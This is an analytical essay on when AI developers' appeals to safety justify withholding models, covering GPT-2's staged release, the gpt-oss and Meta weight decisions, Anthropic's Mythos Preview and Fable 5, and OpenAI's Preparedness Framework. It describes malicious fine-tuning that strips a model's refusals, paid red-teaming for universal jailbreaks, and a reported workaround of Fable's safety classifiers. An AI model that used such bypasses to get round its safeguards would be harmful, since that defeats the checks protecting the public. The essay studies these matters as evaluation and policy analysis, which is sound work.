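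Some critics suspected that OpenAI also kept its training data secret to avoid legal liability, a reason it had not listed. Data taken from the internet may include copyrighted work, and artists were already suing the makers of image generators. When The Verge asked whether liability had played a part, Sutskever answered that training data was technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, raised the same possibility. The suspicion remains unproven, but OpenAI's appeal to both safety and competition does not rule it out.

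The one check OpenAI offered was a plan to give more technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. These advisers might have separated the competitive reasons for secrecy from the safety reasons, but OpenAI would have chosen them and kept the final decision. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but objected to individual companies making such decisions. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but worried about the precedent.

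### What the Musk trial settled

Musk, who had donated $38 million to the OpenAI nonprofit and later founded a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI. He alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had broken a commitment to open-source its large language models, and he treated that commitment as part of a "founding agreement", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI replied that no formal founding agreement existed.

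In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the case to go to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. That claim did not depend on the certificate's flexible wording, because a donor who gives money for a stated purpose can, in principle, bind a charity more tightly than the charity's own documents do.

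The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had abandoned open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and had enriched investors and insiders, Michigan Public (2026) reported. If Sutskever's 2016 reasoning was sound, the charges of abandoning openness and abandoning safety conflict, because a company faithful to safety would eventually have to give up some openness. Musk had agreed with that reasoning at the time. He could still argue that OpenAI had closed its models for profit, and Sutskever's interviews about GPT-4 give that argument some support.

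The jury did not weigh any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that finding on 18 May in less than two hours, without getting past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

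The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had promised to be open or had broken such a promise. It did show a practical difficulty with suing over a gradual reversal: if a company warns of the change early, the time limit for suing may start long before outsiders feel the full effect. Musk filed in August 2024, so a three-year limit reached back only to August 2021, well before GPT-4. OpenAI had been announcing since 2018 that it would share less.

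### Meta's change of course on weights

Weights are a clearer test of openness than papers, because a company either releases them or doesn't. For several years Meta was the best-known large company that released its weights. Its first LLaMA model leaked online in early 2023, and Meta then made open release its policy for the series.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for releasing models openly in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that developers wanted models they could adapt and run without depending on a supplier. Meta had been forced to build its products on Apple's closed phone platform and wanted to avoid relying on a competitor that way again. It did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. He expected that opening any one model would not give rivals a large advantage because the field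 was so competitive. On safety, he argued that more people could examine an open model and fix its faults, and that hostile states could probably steal closed models anyway.

Even then, the commitment was conditional. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that April, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would not open-source a model if its capabilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible. This allowed Meta to withhold a model under a loosely defined condition that Meta itself would judge.

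Zuckerberg signalled a change on 30 July 2025 in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name any dangerous ability or any test for deciding what to release.

On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had never opened everything. He said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and he questioned whether publishing them mainly helped competitors. He added that approaching superintelligence brought a different set of safety concerns. Like OpenAI in 2023, he gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason without ranking them.

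The commercial reason conflicts with Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, which argued that an open release gives competitors little. By the time he gave this reason, Meta had put more than $14 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new superintelligence group. A company that spends that much has more reason to guard the result. In April 2026 Meta launched the group's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model available through Meta's own services, and said it hoped to open later versions.

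Developers who had built on Llama could no longer expect a free successor from Meta, but they kept the models they had already downloaded, which is one advantage of released weights over a promise to release more.

### OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI, by contrast, was moving toward open source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* reported that in early 2025 Altman told Reddit users the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not a top priority. Two years earlier Sutskever, who had since left, had expected the world to come to hold the opposite view.

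That spring Altman promised an open-weight language model, the company's first since GPT-2. He postponed it in June and again on 11 July, a few days before the planned release. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because it could not pull the weights back once they were out. The company published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

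*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, accompanied the weights and examined what a determined attacker might do with the larger model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them, so the researchers retrained the model as an attacker would, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and rewarded it for doing the tasks well. For cybersecurity, they let it write and run code to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

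The researchers compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields, and found that gpt-oss did worse. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but not substantially. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this training the model had not reached "High", and the company released it. Three outside expert groups had reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

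The study's main weakness is that it judges gpt-oss by comparison with o3, so if OpenAI had judged o3 too leniently, it would have judged gpt-oss too leniently as well. Being weaker than o3 also does not make gpt-oss as safe, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off. And "worst case" means the worst that a skilled team could achieve in mid-2025. Attackers can keep the weights for years and apply training methods and tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

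### Irreversibility and marginal risk

Altman's remark that released weights can't be pulled back is the best general defence of caution over open weights. An invented case shows how much this irreversibility matters. A company thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A safe model brings 20 units of benefit once released. A dangerous one causes 1,000 units of harm if the weights are public, but only 20 if it runs as a service that the company can shut down. Testing causes a loss of 2 units and always correctly identifies whether the model is dangerous.

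| Expected value | Release at once | Test first, release if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | −31 | 17 |
| Service the company can withdraw | 18 | 17 |

Publishing the weights at once has an expected value of (0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 1,000), or −31. Testing first raises that by 48 units. For the paid service, the same test slightly lowers the expected value. A company can therefore have a sound reason to delay releasing weights while it offers an equally capable model to paying customers, even though the pattern looks self-serving.

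A company that cites irreversibility to withhold weights indefinitely also needs to argue that its tests are poor or that the possible harm is enormous. Testing and then publishing is still worth 7 units if the test misses one dangerous model in five, but the value falls to −8 if it misses half of them, in which case the company should withhold the weights.

The usual reply is that the harm from releasing a model depends on its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what other available systems already pose. A model barely better than its open rivals adds little. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify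 restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Both judgements concerned much weaker models than today's, so they support the method more than they support any particular release now.

If companies judge a model only by its marginal risk over what rivals have already released, there is no limit on how far risk can rise across the industry. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 3% more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small increase, but the danger has risen by 34%. The gpt-oss study partly avoids this problem because it also compared the model with a fixed threshold.

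### The four tests applied to Meta and OpenAI

The two decisions on weights come out differently under the four tests for whether an appeal to safety follows the risk.

| Test | Meta's move to closed weights | OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company state its evidence at the time? | No, only a general concern about superintelligence | Not in July, but it published a study on release |
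| Does the restriction fit the danger? | Partly: it would limit misuse, but Meta named no dangerous ability | Yes: testing suits a release nobody can undo |
| Does it change with the danger? | Unclear: Meta set no condition for reopening | Yes: OpenAI released the weights after the tests |
| Did the company give anything up? | Some goodwill among developers, in return for control of a costly model | 25 days and some publicity |

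Meta's safety concern may have been sincere despite its poor showing. Zuckerberg had reserved the right to withhold a dangerous model before he had an expensive superintelligence group to protect. But his commercial reason would have led to the same decision even if there were no danger, so outsiders can infer very little from the closed weights about how risky Meta's models are.

There are also reasons to treat OpenAI's result with some caution. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day OpenAI announced the second delay, and OpenAI may have welcomed extra time to avoid comparing poorly with it. OpenAI had also publicly promised the weights by then, so it stood to gain from a finding that they were safe. A sceptic should therefore worry more about whether the study understated the danger than about whether the delay was honest.

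Anyone who doubts the study can download gpt-oss and attempt the same malicious training, which is impossible for outsiders with a closed Muse model from Meta. Withholding weights removes much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether withholding was necessary. Sutskever himself agreed in 2023 that there was "merit" in the idea that wider study of open models would help people develop safeguards.

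The gpt-oss release also bears on OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. Along with the weights, OpenAI published the size and architecture of gpt-oss-120b, even though it reasoned better than the original GPT-4. Such details were evidently not too dangerous to publish in 2025, at least for a model of that strength. OpenAI could fairly answer that it knew less in 2023 and relaxed as it learned more. Even so, the release fits Sutskever's account, in which competition was the main reason for the earlier secrecy.

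### Access in OpenAI's 2026 principles

By April 2026 OpenAI was describing openness mostly as access to its products. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that the company aimed to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and to resist the concentration of power. He made no commitment to publish research or release weights, and mentioned weights only when recalling GPT-2.

This is close to what Sutskever said in 2016 about sharing the benefits of AI without sharing the science. Euronews (2026), comparing the principles with the Charter, also noted the emphasis on giving everyone access. The Decoder objected that Altman had left out a world of many competing providers. If decentralisation means that everyone can use OpenAI's service, the company can claim to spread power while remaining at the centre. People who use a model through OpenAI's servers do benefit, but only while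 OpenAI gives them access.

Altman also reserved the right to restrict access. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He uses "empowerment" to mean giving users wide freedom in how they use AI, and "resilience" to mean society's ability to withstand new dangers, such as a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen. He expected OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

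The new clause covers more than the Charter's. In 2018 OpenAI expected to publish less of its research, while in 2026 it warned that ordinary users might one day be able to do less with its products. Altman did not say who would decide on such a restriction, what evidence it would require, or how long it could last. But restricting products would cost OpenAI revenue, which gives it a reason for restraint that it never had when withholding papers. Altman also promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles, and the Charter's publishing clause contains no such promise.

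## Models held back for safety and later released

In two cases, outsiders could check whether a withheld model was dangerous, because the company later released it or a similar model. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gave it only to selected organisations, and put a model of the same class on general sale nine weeks later. Dario Amodei had a part in both decisions, as a co-signer of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and as Anthropic's chief executive.

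### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could write a page or more of plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time. It sometimes made elementary mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

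OpenAI listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. People could already do all of this by hand, but the company worried that the model would make it much cheaper.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and training data. It quoted a forecast from its Charter, then less than a year old, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that this might be the "early beginnings" of such concerns.

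OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The samples it published showed that GPT-2 could write, but OpenAI had no measurements of how much the full model would help a propagandist or a spammer.

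### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI gave its method a name, staged release, and promised to evaluate the effects after each step. It released four sizes of the model, measured in parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. (It first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of feared misuses and samples of the full model's writing |
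| May | 355 million | A large set of outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection; access to the larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | More than five outside groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | A small further gain in credibility, about 95% detection, and "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

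*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release, describes a test of whether people believed the model's writing. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the genuine article.

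In a second study, Kreps and McCain replaced the hand-picking with a script that screened out obvious faults, because a spammer producing thousands of articles would not read them all. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version, released in August, therefore accounted for 0.65 of the 0.84-point gain between the 355-million version and the full model, or 77%.

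OpenAI justified the last step partly by saying it was small. This argument from marginal risk compares a model with the company's own previous release. In the August announcement that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI had written that the Cornell group's early results and similar work elsewhere made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

OpenAI found the results on detection less reassuring. A simple detector could distinguish the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time. A stronger detector, built by retraining another language model, reached about 95% on text from the full GPT-2. The researchers ran these tests on collections in which half the texts were machine-written, and the share on a real website would usually be much lower.

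Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector classifies both kinds of post correctly 95% of the time. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 91%. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, but it released the full model without coming close to that level.

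Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a fake news generator called GROVER, argued for releasing large models so that researchers could use them to build better detectors. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had such benefits but answered that it also enabled misuse, and that the defences could be beaten.

Researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The retrained models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. If the detector flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, a platform would therefore have good reason to suspect the account of posting machine-generated text.

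Meanwhile, other groups were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the model and decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their version, partly to show that it could be done. The chip company Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's.

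By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what was already public. In its last weeks, then, the delay mostly served to demonstrate the procedure.

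### Why the absence of misuse proves little

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and by talking to security experts and officials. It found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing code for it. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by May, to press coverage of the original announcement, in which OpenAI had warned of misuse.

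This was reasonable evidence about amateurs but much weaker about anyone else. The report divided possible attackers into three tiers: curious or ideological people with few skills, competent programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. The last group had the most to gain and was the hardest to observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

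During most of the monitoring, the public did not have the model that most worried OpenAI. If nobody misused it, the forums would have looked the same whether the delay had worked or the danger had never existed. The researchers learned something about the smaller models, which people could download, but had to make inferences about the withheld one.

Caution can also be right when the feared harm never happens. A company that takes a small precaution against a one-in-twenty risk will seem to have wasted its effort nineteen times out of twenty. A fair judgment of the decision depends on how likely and how serious the harm looked in February 2019, and on the drawbacks of the delay.

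The years after November 2019 are a better test, because anyone could then download the full model. Altman now calls the original fear "misplaced". But people who wanted to flood the internet with machine-written text soon had much better models to do it with, so GPT-2's record suggests that it was too weak to cause much of the harm OpenAI feared, but doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the kind of harm.

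### Publicity or precedent

Some researchers suspected that OpenAI wanted attention. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation that the company was motivated by a desire for hype, but admitted being shocked by how well the model wrote. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which urged the company to publish the model, described a flurry of reports that AI research was becoming too dangerous to release. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence, and thought OpenAI could have handled the release better whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

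The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that, for AI research to progress sustainably, developers had to consider how people might misuse a model. OpenAI replied that it wanted to set a precedent. Biotechnology and computer security already had customs for handling dangerous findings, but AI did not, and it made sense to practise on a model with modest dangers before anyone built a more dangerous one.

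OpenAI would have announced its decision loudly whether it wanted publicity or a precedent, so the announcement doesn't reveal its motive. Its later actions are better evidence. It negotiated legal agreements with four research institutions, published a template for others to copy, paid for months of work on detection, and reported findings that did not make its decision look good. A publicity campaign would not have needed any of this. OpenAI could still have had mixed motives, and both of its announcements about the full model, in February and November, ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

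Others followed the precedent for a while. The makers of GROVER released their model in steps, and Hugging Face and the start-up AI21 Labs held back their larger models. But the precedent proved fragile. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked the weights after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the leak, found no standard period for a staged release, although serious research on a model's social effects can take months or years.

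### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more specific evidence in 2026. Its *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April, reported that in a few weeks Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The company described three examples in detail. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

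The programmers responsible for these systems had fixed all three flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many of the flaws still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Readers can't learn about the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the full description, anyone can check that the two match. A company can use this method to commit itself to evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

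An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. According to Mostly Serious, in Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. By June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project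 Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members.

Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. So on the day it imposed the restriction, Anthropic also stated a condition for lifting it, but it gave no test or number for deciding when the safeguards were good enough.

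### Outside checks on the hacking claims

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, confirmed part of the claim. The institute found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

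Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the broadest review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. The review treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

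Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no disaster had followed its release. Epoch AI attributed much of the similarity in scores to several comparisons having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic's partners had received. Several tests had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models.

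The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as many, in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if it had been run as much. The start-up AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

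Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that programmers had already searched with several AI scanners. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Other users found that it raised relatively few false alarms, probably because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This saves experts time even if an older model could have found the same flaw.

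Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster or suffer more successful attacks. This supports the restriction, but on narrower grounds than Anthropic's announcement gave. The main danger was that the model could turn known flaws into attacks, which other companies' models could not do as well for a few months.

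### The general release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic decided that its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. It also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for its security partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the public release came less than three months after the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient.

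The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. They flag requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests in Fable's place, and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless questions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

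Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers as a test. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the British AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. "Robust enough" was therefore Anthropic's own judgement that the remaining tricks would be slow and difficult to find.

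One of the classifiers blocks distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic justifies this on safety grounds, arguing that someone might release a copy without safeguards. The classifier would be worth having for commercial reasons alone, so it is weak evidence of how much danger the company sees in distillation.

The release was consistent with the terms Anthropic set in April. Anthropic had said that models of this class could follow once safeguards existed, and it never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. But it had named the kind of evidence it was waiting for without saying how much would be enough, so outsiders who took the April announcement to mean that the technology was too dangerous for the public had less warning than they might have wanted.

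### The government steps in

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

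The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The concern came from a finding by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

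The two sides disagreed about how much the workaround unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder account, saying that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

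Ma (2026) reported that a security company's chief executive who had seen the findings also said the research was not geared towards attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, the results in Amazon's report did not show any ability unique to Fable. That leaves open whether the same trick, pushed further, could have produced something worse. Anthropic thought it could not, because the trick had reached only the classifiers' outer margin, where they blocked harmless requests as a precaution.

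The order was also poorly suited to the stated danger. Export controls restrict access by nationality and location, but a method for getting around safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Officials may have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal power available.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks had been spent ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

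The episode let critics ask why, if the technology was so dangerous, Anthropic had released Fable at all, and why it objected when the government restricted it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised this question, though it found Anthropic's actions understandable. It argued that whether this particular model justified the government's order was beside the point, because a later model soon would. Anthropic answered that the danger lay in the unguarded model, which it had kept restricted throughout.

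### Was computing power the real reason?

A rival explanation for the April restriction is that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the model to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported in May that this suspicion was growing as customers complained about unreliable service and outside analysts doubted how large the advance was. Anthropic said it restricted the model purely for safety. In June, The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* described a version of the theory in which large new deals for computing power had made the general release possible.

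Some facts fit this theory. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and Fable 5 cost $50. Anthropic said in June that it was short of capacity. It included Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first, and said it would bring the model back as a standard feature when it had enough computing power. The free credits for Glasswing partners are weak evidence against the theory, because Anthropic had capped them and could plan for the load.

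Anthropic's choice of users in April fits less well with a shortage of computing capacity, because it chose organisations by the software they maintained. A company short of capacity can raise the price, limit each customer's use or start a waiting list. In June, Anthropic rationed Fable by subscription plan and usage credit.

The best evidence comes from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June. They are the same underlying model at the same price, so they should need about the same computing power to run. Yet Anthropic sold the guarded version to anyone and kept the unguarded one for approved users, a difference that a shortage of machines cannot explain. The restriction was still in place in October, when Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals apply for the level of access their work requires.

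This shows that Anthropic had a safety policy it was willing to apply when capacity made no difference, but capacity may still have played a part in April. If the company could not have met the demand, it would have given up less by restricting the model, which would have made the safety decision easier.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
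| Evidence at the time | Samples of writing and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of real flaws, working exploits, and later outside tests |
| Fit of the restriction | Partial: others could copy the model, and people had little to repair in the meantime | Close: defenders could fix flaws before attackers had an equal model |
| Condition for lifting it | None at first, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no stated standard |
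| Cost to the company | Months of research and negotiation, but no lost sales | Nine weeks of wider sales, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in gifts |

The cases differ most in their evidence. Anyone could have read GPT-2's samples and still been unsure whether they threatened public debate. Testing can show whether a flaw crashes a computer, and the software's maintainers confirmed the flaw by fixing it. Some of this difference is luck, because computer security has quick, definite tests and disinformation has hardly any. OpenAI could not have produced comparable proof in 2019 even if its fear had been justified.

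OpenAI hoped the public would use the delay to become more sceptical of what it read, a slow change that is hard to measure. Anthropic's partners used their delay to fix flaws that an attacker would have looked for, and each fix made the later release less dangerous. This is the strongest argument for the Glasswing restriction, and it holds even if Epoch AI is right that older models could have found many of the same flaws.

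It is harder to compare what each company gave up by holding its model back. OpenAI had no product to protect in 2019, so it gave up little by withholding GPT-2. Anthropic gave up more, but its $100 million in credits was valued at list price, and supplying them presumably cost less. Its partners were also large companies that would pay for the model once the credits ran out. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in the same half-year. A reputation for having the most powerful model could have helped it with investors.

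In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus sees the same tactic of "scare, hype, release" repeated over seven years. The sequence is real, but a company that honestly feared a model, studied it and then found a safer way to release it would follow the same steps. His criticism fits GPT-2 better than Mythos Preview, because outsiders confirmed much of Mythos Preview's danger in 2026 and Anthropic never released the version without safeguards to the public.

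OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing its weights, but Anthropic kept Fable 5 on servers it controlled and withdrew it from every customer within a day of the government's order.

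## OpenAI's conditions for releasing dangerous models

OpenAI wrote its conditions in advance, in the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, whereas Anthropic set its terms for Mythos-class models after seeing what Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI rewrote its main condition in April 2025. In August 2026 it had to apply the rules to Astra, the first model it suspected of reaching the framework's top level.

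### From a risk level to a judgement

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company tested each model twice in every risk area, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if those scores were "high" or below.

In biology, for example, a model scored medium if it gave trained experts meaningfully better help with making a known weapon. It scored high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course. To release a high-scoring model, OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards stopped people with only basic training from getting that help.

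In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating models' risk with safeguards in place. A model that reaches the High threshold now keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report on how the harm could occur, what would prevent it, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. An internal advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

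OpenAI gave a technical reason for the change. It called repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and wanted to assess each safeguard separately. The criticism is sound, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of such questions even if a patient attacker could persuade it to answer. The repeated test also doesn't measure defences outside the model, such as closing suspicious accounts.

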